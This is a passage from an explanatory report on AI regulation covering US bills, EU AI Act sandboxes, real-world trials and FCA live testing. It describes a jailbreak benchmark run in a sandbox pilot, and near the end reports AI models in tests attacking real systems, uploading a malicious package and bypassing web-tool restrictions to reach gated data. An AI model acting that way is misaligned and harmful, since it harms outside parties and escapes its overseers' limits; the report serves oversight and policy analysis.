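*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three US proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

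Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Private verification organisations would examine developers, and a new under secretary of commerce would license and supervise those organisations, according to her summary of the July version (Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). That would give the government more control over auditors than it has under the Accord. The July text would not address a biased hiring tool, because it covers catastrophic risks, which include a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

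Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to how the FDA treats high-risk devices. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would again do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that voluntary testing already has some influence in practice.

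Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Testing before internal use matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has it, as the UK institute's cyber tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable when a model's unintended actions harm third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

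The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three sponsors, one of them a Republican, published an outline on 19 November under the title *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill not passed by then.

### The dispute over approval before release

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

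Supporters of binding rules argue that companies cannot be trusted to judge their own products while competing to sell them. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders for government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition argued that voluntary evaluations "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though no law required it to, which is some evidence on the other side.

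David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can afford evaluators, lawyers and delays that would ruin a small competitor, so strict rules may protect their position. Sacks had already called "unnecessary regulation" the biggest threat to American innovation, in a post that CGTN (2026) quoted in June.

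The worry has a basis. Anthropic would probably cope with its own proposal better than a new company could, and a regulator that depends on the leading developers for technical staff may come to see problems as they do. Critics also have some evidence from medical devices, since the FDA's list still had none based on generative AI in September 2026. The list alone doesn't show whether the FDA is keeping out unreliable products or the procedure is too slow for a technology that changes every few months.

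Regulatory capture is a weaker objection to Amodei's plan than it first appears. The waiting period would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, and a revenue threshold could exempt small developers from the most expensive requirements. The Accord is also more open to capture than any of the three proposals in Congress, because the companies write the standards, choose the auditors and decide what to do about the findings. If capture is the main concern, it would be better for the government to set the standards in public and assign the auditors.

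Deciding what the authority should require is a harder problem for any approval system. The FDA can ask whether a stroke detector finds strokes, but there is no agreed measure of how safe a general-purpose model must be, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. Until better tests exist, letting an authority block a model on specific evidence of danger is easier to justify than requiring a licence for every release, because officials who had to certify models as safe would often be guessing.

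### The rules side by side

The table covers laws and promises as they stand in December 2026. It omits the three proposals in Congress, which bind nobody yet.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Who tests | Against what | Who decides | What becomes public | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems: law, duties from December 2027 | Listed use or regulated product | Provider, or a notified body for some systems | Legal requirements, mostly without numbers | Provider or notified body | For most listed uses, a database entry with the declaration and instructions | New assessment if the modification is substantial |
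| US medical devices: law | Medical purpose and level of risk | Manufacturer | A similar device, or evidence of safety and effectiveness | FDA | Summary of the decision | New submission if significant, unless a plan covers it |
| China, generative AI: law | Public service that can shape opinion | Provider, with checks by the regulator | Numerical pass marks | Regulator | Names of filed services | In-house reassessment after important updates |
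| South Korea, high-impact AI: law, fines deferred | Use with a serious effect on safety or rights | Provider | Duties to manage risk, without a pass mark | Provider, with later orders from the ministry | Notice to users | Continuing risk management |
| Colorado: law from January 2027 | Software that materially influences an important decision | Nobody has to | No test | Company, with later enforcement by the attorney general | Notice to the people affected | No test to repeat |
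| New York City, hiring tools: law | Tool that largely drives a hiring decision | Auditor paid by the employer | Impact ratios, without a pass mark | Employer | Audit summary | New audit every year |
| EU models with systemic risk: law | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer, often with outside evaluators | Duty to assess and reduce risks | Developer, with later orders from the Commission | Summary of training content | Continuing assessment |
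| White House Accord: promise | Company has signed | Internal team and a hired auditor | Company's own standards | Company | Audit reports go to the board | Monitoring during training and use |

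## Setting up a regulatory sandbox

In a regulatory sandbox, an authority that doesn't yet know what to require of an AI system can study a real one with its provider, without having to approve or reject it. The EU AI Act requires every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the deadline by a year. At that time, only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox in operation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Most authorities therefore still had to make the main design choices.

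### The legal basis

A regulator can start a sandbox on its own initiative or wait for a law. Ahern notes that many of the financial sandboxes in EU countries have no basis in statute and that some have no transparent operating rules. An informal sandbox is quick to start and easy to change, but the regulator can promise only its own leniency. It can't stop another authority from fining a participant or permit a use of personal data that data protection law forbids.

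The EU chose to establish sandboxes through legislation. *Article 57* of the AI Act creates the duty to set them up and defines the authorities' powers, *Article 58* requires the Commission to write common rules, and *Article 59* allows some reuse of personal data. The Commission's draft of these rules, the *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), was open for comment until 13 January 2026. On 6 March, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, sent the Commission its formal comments.

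The regulation still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The Commission had not adopted it by 1 April, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and Buscemi and colleagues were still calling it a draft in October. The 2025 text also contains the old deadline of August 2026, so the Commission has to revise it. Authorities can use it for planning, but its details may still change.

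The draft encourages countries to run pilots before they formally designate their AI authorities. A pilot gives staff useful practice. However, the Act protects participants from fines only if they follow guidance from the national competent authority, so a company in an early pilot probably doesn't have that protection.

### The host authority

The obvious host for a sandbox is the authority that will later supervise AI systems on the market. Its officials know how they would interpret the law in an inspection, which makes their guidance valuable. But they may later have to act against a company that followed their advice. Ahern observes that the Act expects member states to simultaneously promote innovation, explain the rules, supervise companies and enforce the law. A separate innovation agency would avoid the conflict, but the inspectors would not have to follow its advice. A reasonable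 compromise is to have two teams in one authority. The sandbox team gives its guidance in writing, and the inspectors read it but reach their own decisions.

If a system processes personal data, as a CV-screening tool always does, Article 57 requires the host to involve the data protection authority in supervising that part of the project. Other regulators must also take part if the system falls within their remit. The EDPS asked the Commission to specify how the host should consult them, because the host can suspend a project over a risk to fundamental rights and other bodies may know more about those rights.

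A small country may not have enough specialists for its own sandbox. It can set one up jointly with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage. Sharing works well for technical questions, such as how to measure a miss rate, but less well where national law matters. In employment, for example, the host would need a labour lawyer from each country.

The AI Office may also run an EU-level sandbox, but only for the systems it supervises, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A CV tool built on another company's language model doesn't qualify. The AI Office must give priority to small and mid-sized companies, though few of them develop general-purpose models. The Commission originally planned to open this sandbox in 2028, as the parliamentary database IPEX records, but the final law makes it optional.

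### Choosing the participants

The draft regulation has broad conditions for eligibility. Any public or private provider can apply if its system is not yet on the market, or if it is about to make a substantial modification to one that is. It may apply together with a deployer, so the provider of the CV tool could bring along two employers. The authority then considers:

- whether the project faces a specific legal or practical difficulty that requires a sandbox
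- how much the authority and other companies could learn from it
- its contribution to the public interest
- its maturity and economic viability
- how innovative the system is.

The authority must reply within three months, and a rejected applicant can appeal under national law. Small companies have priority and normally pay nothing.

These criteria can conflict, because a very novel product may raise no difficult legal question and an ordinary one may raise a question that hundreds of companies share. Suppose the CV tool works much like its competitors, but the supplier of its language model replaces the model every few months. The provider wants to know which replacements count as substantial modifications. An authority that selected for novelty would reject this project, although the answer would help almost every provider that rents a model. It is better to give more weight to learning,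 as the data policy think tank CIPL (2025) also recommends.

The EDPS objected to the criterion of economic viability because the AI Act doesn't mention it and authorities may find it impossible to judge. The objection is sound, since AI regulators have no particular skill in predicting sales, and the criterion could favour companies that already have investors. Authorities could instead ask for evidence that the provider has the staff and money to finish the project.

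The EDPS also wanted authorities to consider a project's objectives, and which other regulators it needs, before selecting it. Under the draft, these details appear only in the sandbox plan, which the two sides write after selection, so an authority could accept a project and then find that it lacks the staff for it. The EDPS also suggested organising some sandboxes by technology as well as by sector. A bias in a language model can affect hiring, lending and health care, and officials who see only hiring tools may miss the common cause.

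### The sandbox plan

The provider and the authority agree on a sandbox plan before work starts. The draft regulation lists what it must contain, and for the CV tool the entries might look like this:

| Required content | Invented entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| End date | Six months after the start |
| Objectives and scope | Decide which changes of language model need a new conformity assessment |
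| Legal requirements | Articles 9, 10, 15 and 43(4) of the AI Act |
| Personal data | 10,000 past applications from two employers; data protection authority takes part |
| Safeguards and incidents | Results don't affect any applicant; provider reports a data leak within 24 hours |
| Real-world testing | None at this stage |

With a narrow plan like this one, the authority can give a definite answer, and the provider does the rest of the conformity assessment on its own. A plan covering every requirement in the Act would help a young company that has never dealt with product law, but it could take years and end in general advice.

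The draft does not require the plan to name tests, sample sizes or pass marks, so an authority should add them. The authority and the provider may change the plan by agreement, so they should keep earlier versions and record the reason for each change. The EDPS also wanted the plan to specify which categories of personal data the provider may use and how it will protect people's rights.

### Data, liability and fines

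Article 59 of the AI Act lets a provider use personal data in a sandbox even if it was collected for another purpose. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls the article very restrictive, because the provider must meet all ten of its conditions. For example, the system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as public health or environmental protection, and the provider must keep the data in an isolated environment that only authorised people can access. All other data protection duties continue to apply, as Recital 140 makes clear.

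A developer of cancer-detection software could use Article 59 to test on old hospital scans, but it does not cover the provider of a CV tool for private employers because such hiring is not a listed area. The EDPS asked the Commission to state plainly that projects outside Article 59 still need their own legal basis for using personal data. People send a CV to get a job, and many would object if the employer passed it to a software company for experiments. Legislators could still have widened the list, since real applications reveal errors that synthetic ones miss. However, the strongest reason for an exception is to look for bias, and Article 4a already allows the use of sensitive data for that under strict conditions.

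Participants remain liable for any damage they cause to others. If the CV tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant during a supervised trial, the applicant can sue under the ordinary rules, whatever the authority agreed to. A government could offer to cover such claims to attract small companies, but the provider would then have less reason to be careful. Requiring insurance would protect applicants better, because a start-up may be unable to pay them.

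Under Article 57, no authority may fine a sandbox participant for breaching the AI Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection covers breaches of another law only if the authority responsible for that law took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance. A provider that tests on personal data should therefore get written guidance from the data protection authority, not just a note that its officials attended the meetings.

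The liability rule covers "providers and prospective providers", but the protection from AI Act fines mentions only prospective providers. A company that enters the sandbox to modify a product already on sale might therefore lack that protection, so it should ask about this before signing the plan.

The authority also needs the power to stop a test. Under Article 57 it can suspend a project, temporarily or permanently, if a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights has no effective remedy. The draft also allows suspension for breach of the plan. A provider will want narrow grounds, so that an overcautious official can't end an expensive project over a minor fault. One solution is to define the triggers in the plan, for example a pause of up to ten days after any leak of applicants' data. Trials on real people need further safeguards, such as consent and a way to reverse decisions.

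### Technical testing: a worked example

Some sandboxes offer only legal advice, while others also test the system. Advice is cheaper and may be all a company needs if it only wants to know whether the law covers its product. But lawyers can't tell from a description whether a CV-screening tool misses qualified applicants or obeys instructions hidden in a CV.

Buscemi and colleagues describe a pilot that included testing. An Italian start-up had built a language-model assistant that helps companies write data protection impact assessments. European data protection law requires these assessments before an organisation uses personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. The assistant asks questions in English, French or Italian and drafts the assessment from the answers. The EU-funded project EUSAIR, which coordinates sandbox pilots, played the authority's role and supplied legal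 experts. A research institute in Luxembourg tested the assistant, and a product manager and a developer represented the start-up.

The tester measured how well the assistant completed assessments in different languages and with different underlying models. It also ran StrongReject, a benchmark for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. A "non-trivial proportion" of the attacks succeeded. After the start-up added guardrails, the tester ran the benchmark again and found that the assistant resisted jailbreaks better. Legal experts then assessed the remaining risk. EUSAIR attached the test report, with the results of both rounds and the experts' comments, to its official exit report.

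The start-up used the sandbox as intended, fixing a security fault before launch that it might otherwise have learned about from an attacker. The size of the improvement is unknown, because Buscemi and colleagues give no attack success rates. Running the same benchmark twice can also exaggerate progress. Suppose 60 of 300 attacks succeed before a fix and 15 after it, a drop from 20% to 5%. If the developers knew the attacks, they may have blocked only those particular prompts. The tester then tries 300 new attacks of similar difficulty, and 45 succeed, or 15%, so the improvement is only a third as large as it first appeared. An authority should keep some attacks secret for the second round, and check that the guardrails don't also block legitimate questions.

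The pilot was also a trial of the researchers' own software for running such assessments, though it covered only some of the parts. The team used the common format for results, the shared dashboard and the report generator. It did not use these:

- The qualification step, in which a language model turns a questionnaire into a profile of the system, which testers then use to select tests. In internal use it sometimes put a system in the wrong sector or left out groups of people whom the system affects.
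- The engine that runs the tests. The tester ran both tests outside it and imported the results.
- The tamper-evident log. The pilot produced no log at all.

The pilot is fair evidence that the software can combine results from different tools into one report, but not that it can choose suitable tests or protect the evidence. The experts also interpreted the same results differently depending on whether their background was technical, legal or in the product's field. An authority should state in the plan who will settle such disagreements.

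### The exit report and its publication

At the end of a project, the provider can ask for written proof of what it completed, and the authority must write an exit report. Under the draft, it has two months to deliver the report. The report covers the legal requirements examined, how the two sides resolved the main questions, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. It should also identify the exact version of the system and list anything left untested.

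Article 57 allows publication of the full exit report only if both the provider and the authority agree. Even the Commission needs the provider's agreement to read it. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to enter a sandbox and to be frank about faults, but it prevents competitors with the same legal question from learning how it was resolved. CIPL recommends strong protection for commercial secrets and the publication of exit reports or summaries.

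Letting providers choose whether to publish their reports will probably also distort the public record. Suppose ten projects finish, six without serious problems and four with them. If providers publish reports on five of the six but only one of the four, 83% of the published reports will describe projects without serious problems, compared with 60% of all finished projects.

The draft offers a partial remedy by letting the authority publish key findings that contain no confidential information. The provider must identify possible secrets in the sandbox plan, and the authority may presume that it can disclose the rest. The EDPS found it unclear whether the authority can use this power in every case or only when a provider refuses to publish the full report. It would be best for the authority to use it every time and publish a short summary of the legal question, the answer, the test methods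 and any incident. Authorities must also publish annual reports or extracts from them, but a yearly overview may be too general to show a provider how to test its own tool.

### Whether a sandbox may relax the rules

In finance, a company often needs a licence before it can serve customers, so a sandbox that offers a temporary or limited licence is valuable to it. Regulators disagree about how far to relax their rules, and Ahern notes that the more traditional ones refuse to relax any. The AI Act gives authorities no general power to waive its requirements. Ahern argues that providers may stay away as a result, because participation is voluntary and they would be sharing confidential information with a regulator without any relief from the rules.

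Another argument is that if every participant follows every rule, the authority never finds out which rules are unnecessary. CIPL wants regulators to show "forbearance where appropriate", meaning they would use their discretion not to enforce a rule strictly while they discuss the problem with the company.

The case against waivers is that they move risk from the company to people who may not know about the experiment. A job applicant rejected by software in a sandbox still loses the job. Competitors outside the sandbox must still follow rules that the participant can ignore. A waiver would also help a provider less than it might expect, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act already exempts most testing before launch, except real-world testing. For example, a provider that tests its CV tool on old applications in a laboratory is limited mainly by data protection law, which an AI authority can't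 waive.

The Act is also less rigid than its critics suggest. The protection from fines is a form of forbearance, Article 59 relaxes a data protection rule, and Article 57 requires authorities to use their discretion to support innovation. If legislators want to go further, they could let authorities relax paperwork duties, such as the required format of a log, but keep the duties that protect people during the test.

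On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Member states should set clear terms on eligibility, liability, intellectual property and confidentiality, and have procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause harm. The text also encourages cross-border sandboxes, in which the countries agree in advance how to divide responsibility.

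These principles are a non-binding recommendation, which the Commission proposed for areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, according to its press release on Europalov. They do not loosen the AI Act. A country could follow the recommendation for delivery drones, for example, if no EU law already provided for a sandbox. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That would depend on legislators permanently changing rules that experiments show to be unnecessary.

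### Whether completing a sandbox should count as compliance

Providers that follow a harmonised standard get a presumption of conformity, but those that complete a sandbox do not. Ahern expects this to make sandboxes less attractive than applying the standards and doing the conformity assessment directly, without months of supervision. Under the draft regulation, too, leaving a sandbox creates no presumption and doesn't amount to approval.

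Article 57 requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take the exit report "positively into account" and to speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. This could help the provider of a stadium face recognition system, whose notified body might accept some of the sandbox tests. It would help the provider of a CV tool much less, because that provider assesses its own product and will need the report only if a market surveillance authority inspects it.

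Ahern's comparison will become stronger as more standards appear. At present, a provider has no standard for judging whether its accuracy test is good enough, so a regulator's written opinion on the test may be worth several months of work, even without a presumption of conformity.

There are good reasons not to grant a presumption of conformity to systems that have been through a sandbox. A project may examine only three of the Act's requirements, and customers could easily assume that the presumption covers the others. The provider may also change the system after it leaves the sandbox. An authority that had in effect certified a tool would be reluctant to admit later that it was wrong. The companies it selected would also have a legal advantage over those it turned away, whereas a standard is open to every provider.

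A better solution would be to define what "positively into account" means. For example, if the exit report covers the same version, intended purpose and requirement as the conformity assessment, a notified body could accept the sandbox's results after repeating a small sample of the tests. It could no longer do so after a substantial modification. Providers would save time, and the notified body would remain responsible for the certificate.

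### Choosing the laxest country

Companies may look for the country with the easiest sandbox, which Ahern calls "sandbox arbitrage". The European Parliamentary Research Service gives a similar warning, because some national authorities will have more resources than others. Ahern also reports that governments hope an early sandbox will attract AI companies, which gives them a motive to compete.

The draft lets any provider apply, and Article 58 of the Act, as enacted in 2024, requires participation in one country's sandbox to carry the same legal effects throughout the EU. Suppose one authority insists on a paired test and data from 1,000 applicants in each group, while another holds four meetings with the company's lawyers. A provider could leave either sandbox with an exit report of the same legal standing.

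This is still a prediction, because there were too few sandboxes in 2026 for companies to choose between. A company may also go abroad for good reasons, such as a quicker decision or officials who know its technology. The common rules should help by requiring the same selection criteria and contents for plans and reports everywhere. But they would not make the tests equally demanding, because the draft leaves the tests to each authority.

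The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings the national authorities together, can issue templates and guidance, and could use them to set a minimum list of tests for common products such as hiring tools. Authorities could also review a few of one another's exit reports each year. Weak exit reports do limited harm because they create no presumption of conformity. An inspector in another country can give them little weight and ask the provider for better evidence.

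## Running a staged trial on real users

Nobody can miss out on a job because of a sandbox test on old applications, but the test doesn't show how people behave once the software affects real decisions. Applicants may rewrite their CVs to suit it, and busy recruiters may stop opening the applications it ranks low. Before launch, a provider can find out whether this happens only by testing on real people, so it has to design the trial to keep any harm small.

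In 2025 the FCA asked for views on letting financial firms test AI on real customers. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses. Some respondents said models can behave very differently in use than in validation. Others described data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually moves away from the data it was trained on. A few added that firms increasingly chain several models together, so testing each one alone misses faults in how they interact. These are opinions, some from AI companies and consultancies that might sell testing services. The sepsis model, which did much worse in a Michigan hospital than its developer had reported, is stronger evidence that models can behave differently in use.

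### How a trial limits harm

The simplest way to protect users is to limit how many take part in the trial. A fault that harms one applicant in 100 would harm about three people in a trial of 300, but about 3,000 in a release to 300,000.

Applicants should also know about the trial and be free to refuse. For refusal to be a real option, the employer must have a recruiter read the applications of those who refuse just as carefully.

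Decisions must be reversible, so in hiring a recruiter should check each application the tool has marked down before the rejection goes out. The recruiter needs enough time and authority to overrule the tool, and should preferably record a judgement before seeing the score. In the mammography experiment described earlier, even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

Finally, the provider should write down in advance what will stop the trial, and move to a larger group only after the trial has passed with the smaller one. A company that has spent months on a trial will be tempted to explain away a failure it didn't define beforehand.

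### The EU rules for trials outside a sandbox

Article 60 of the AI Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people before its conformity assessment, without going through a sandbox. If the provider meets the conditions, the trial does not count as placing the system on the market. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* requires the provider to first send a real-world testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the trial will run. The plan covers the trial's objectives, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.

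If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the trial as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This protects providers from slow officials, but an understaffed authority could approve risky trials without anyone having read the applications. Member states would do better to require an explicit decision for any trial that can affect someone's job, health or income.

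A trial may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. A provider from outside the EU needs a legal representative there. The provider must also register the trial in the EU database, but the public can see the entry only if the provider agrees. Companies can therefore keep unsuccessful trials from the public, although the authorities will know about them.

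The 2026 amendments did not change the conditions that protect participants. Under the 2024 text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 60*, qualified people must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The provider is liable for any damage, and the authority can inspect the trial unannounced.

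If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. It must then reduce the risk at once, suspend the trial until it has done so, or end the trial. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination against applicants would count.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61* sets out the rules on consent. Before the trial, the provider must explain in clear language:

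- what the trial is for and what inconvenience it may cause
- how it will work and how long it will last
- the right to refuse or withdraw without any disadvantage
- how to ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded
- the trial's registration number and whom to contact.

The provider must date and document the consent and give the participant a copy. The only exception is for law enforcement trials where asking for consent would make the test impossible, and those trials must have no negative effect on the people concerned.

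These rules suit a hiring tool, since every applicant already fills in a form, but they are hard to apply to the stadium face recognition system. A private stadium can't use the police exception, and it could hardly collect dated consent from 40,000 spectators at the gates. The stadium could open a separate entrance for volunteers, but people banned from the stadium are unlikely to volunteer, so the provider would need actors to play them.

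Few providers of hiring tools are likely to use Article 60 before December 2027. Until then they can sell their tools without a conformity assessment, so they have little reason to ask permission for a trial.

### Regulated products and Article 60a

The 2024 version of Article 60 covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council extended it in July 2026 to AI in the products listed in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Other laws on testing those products still apply, so the maker of stroke-detection software must also follow the EU's rules on clinical studies.

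The new Article 60a covers the products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars, trains, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery. It lets each member state decide whether to allow such trials. A state that does must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. Authorities must also remove practical obstacles, for instance by giving a company access to public roads.

Article 60a is stricter than Article 60 in that the provider and the authority must agree on the plan, so the authority's silence doesn't seem to be enough. It is looser in that it includes most of Article 60's safeguards but not registration in the EU database or the requirement that the system's output be reversible. The second omission is understandable, because a collision can't be reversed. But a trial that can't undo harm needs more protection beforehand, such as a low speed limit, a closed road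 or a safety driver. The Act requires "a high level of protection" but doesn't specify any such measures, so national frameworks should specify them.

It is also unclear whose consent a road trial needs. The Act defines a trial's subjects as the people who participate in it, which would include a passenger but perhaps not a pedestrian crossing in front of the car. National frameworks should settle this too, probably by replacing individual consent with public notice and stricter limits on where the car may drive.

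### What a clean run proves

Suppose a provider defines a serious failure of its CV tool as scoring an applicant on someone else's CV or on a document the tool couldn't read. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, it is roughly:

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

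A trial of 1,000 cases with no failures rules out only failure rates above 3 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 cases with no failures.

The upper bound depends on the cases being independent. Suppose the 1,000 applications came in response to 20 job adverts, and a badly formatted advert makes the tool fail on everyone who answers it. The provider has then effectively tested 20 cases, and the upper bound is about 14%. Trials should include many employers and adverts as well as many applicants.

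The formula also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If recruiters catch only half of them, the bound for a trial with no recorded failures doubles to 6/*n*. The provider can plant errors to estimate the share that recruiters catch, as in the test of human oversight described earlier.

### A three-stage plan

The formula gives a simple way to choose the size of each stage. The plan below is for the CV tool and assumes each employer receives 500 applications a month and everyone consents.

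| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Employers | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Role of the tool | Scores stay hidden until recruiters have decided | Sets the order, and recruiters read everything | Proposes a shortlist, and recruiters read every other application before any rejection |
| Duration | Under 3 weeks | 2 months | 6 months |
| Failure rates ruled out by a clean stage | Above 1% | Above 0.1% | Above 0.01% |
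| Chance that a tool failing once in 1,000 cases passes the stage | 74% | 5% | Almost none |

The trial stops at the first serious failure. A tool that fails once in 1,000 cases would probably pass the first stage but not the second. If the trial had started with the 30,000 applicants in the third stage and had no stopping rule, the tool would have mishandled about 30 of them.

The plan takes just under nine months, within Article 60's one-year limit. If only half the applicants agree to take part, it takes about 17 months and exceeds the limit. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse, for example by being more confident about their CVs, so a clean result may not apply to everyone. Many small providers will not reach the third stage before launch, and they should state in their instructions which failure rate they have ruled out.

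A rule that allows no failures can reject good tools. A tool that fails only once in 100,000 cases still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in the third stage. The provider could plan to accept one failure, which would lower that tool's chance of failing the stage to about 8%, but the stage would then need about 47,400 applicants to support the same bound. The provider must choose the rule before the trial starts, because deciding to accept a failure after it has happened makes the bound invalid.

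Fairness and miss rates each need their own pass mark and sample size, because a tool can handle every document correctly and still treat women unfairly.

### Looking at the results more than once

Testers can check for serious failures every day if the rule is to stop at the first one. Frequent checks don't make the trial easier to pass, because the tool must still complete every case without a serious failure.

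Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm when the provider uses a significance test, for example to compare selection rates for men and women. If the tool treats them alike, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the provider tests the accumulating data at five equally spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%. With 20 tests it is about 25%. One remedy is to set a stricter level for each test. With five tests, a level of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall chance at 5%.

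Repeated attempts are more dangerous because they give bad tools more chances to pass. A tool that fails in 1% of cases has a 5% chance of handling 300 applicants without a failure. If the provider can restart the stage after every failure, and its fixes don't change the failure rate, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40%. A regulator shown only the last run would think the tool had passed.

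The plan should therefore limit the number of restarts, and the final report should list them all. If the provider wants two attempts while holding the risk of passing such a tool to 5%, each attempt needs about 370 clean cases instead of 300. After a failure, the provider should find and fix the cause before restarting the count from zero.

### The FCA's AI Live Testing

The FCA has run supervised trials of this kind since October 2025 through AI Live Testing. Under the *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, a firm must have a well-developed system, plan to deploy it within the next few months and have done some testing already. It must also be able to show how it would test the system against clearly defined risks. The system has to matter to financial services, and human resources uses may be ineligible, so a bank probably couldn't enter its CV-screening tool.

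The work has three phases. The firm first discusses the system's purpose, design and main risks with the FCA and Advai, a company that provides technical support. They then examine the firm's proposed tests, safeguards and monitoring. In the last phase, the firm runs the system in the live market, monitors it against the agreed risks and metrics, and evaluates the findings with the FCA. This takes about six months, depending on the system. The FCA may offer individual guidance or waive a rule, and it can suspend a firm's participation at any time, but it does not certify the system.

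The first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) added eight more, among them Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include support for investors, explanations of credit scores, detection of money laundering, and AI agents that make payments.

The terms of reference set no cap on customers, no minimum sample and no common stopping rule, and leave the safeguards to be worked out for each system. This flexibility suits such different products, but the safeguards may be uneven. A firm can correct a misleading explanation of a credit score the next day, whereas money an agent has sent to a fraudster may be impossible to recover. A trial of payment agents should at least limit the size of each payment and the agent's total spending.

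The main publication to draw on these trials so far is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice published on 19 October. It also draws on the FCA's ordinary supervision and its contacts with industry. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes it as help with applying existing rules. O’Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026) highlights the risk that firms depend too heavily on their suppliers. The FCA had planned to publish its evaluation of the trials by the end of 2026, but now expects it in the first quarter of 2027.

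### When the test itself causes harm

In a staged trial, the people at risk have agreed to take part. A test of an AI agent can also harm people who don't know about the test, because the agent can act on any system it can reach.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Models then attacked real systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

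Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude in tests and in everyday work inside the company. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier attacks. But when a model submits forms to strangers, low impact is partly luck, because the developer cannot control what the recipients do with them.

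*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Anthropic's disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the European Union was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the AI Act covers models that escape a test.

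It is unclear whether the Act's safety duties cover an unreleased general-purpose model that reaches the internet by mistake during testing. The Act exempts most testing before launch, and Article 60 does not fit this case well because legislators wrote it for planned trials of high-risk systems. The exemption seems less likely to apply to a model already on sale. Legislators could remove the doubt by applying safety duties to any test that can affect outsiders, whether or not the developer intended it to.

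### What a containment rule should require

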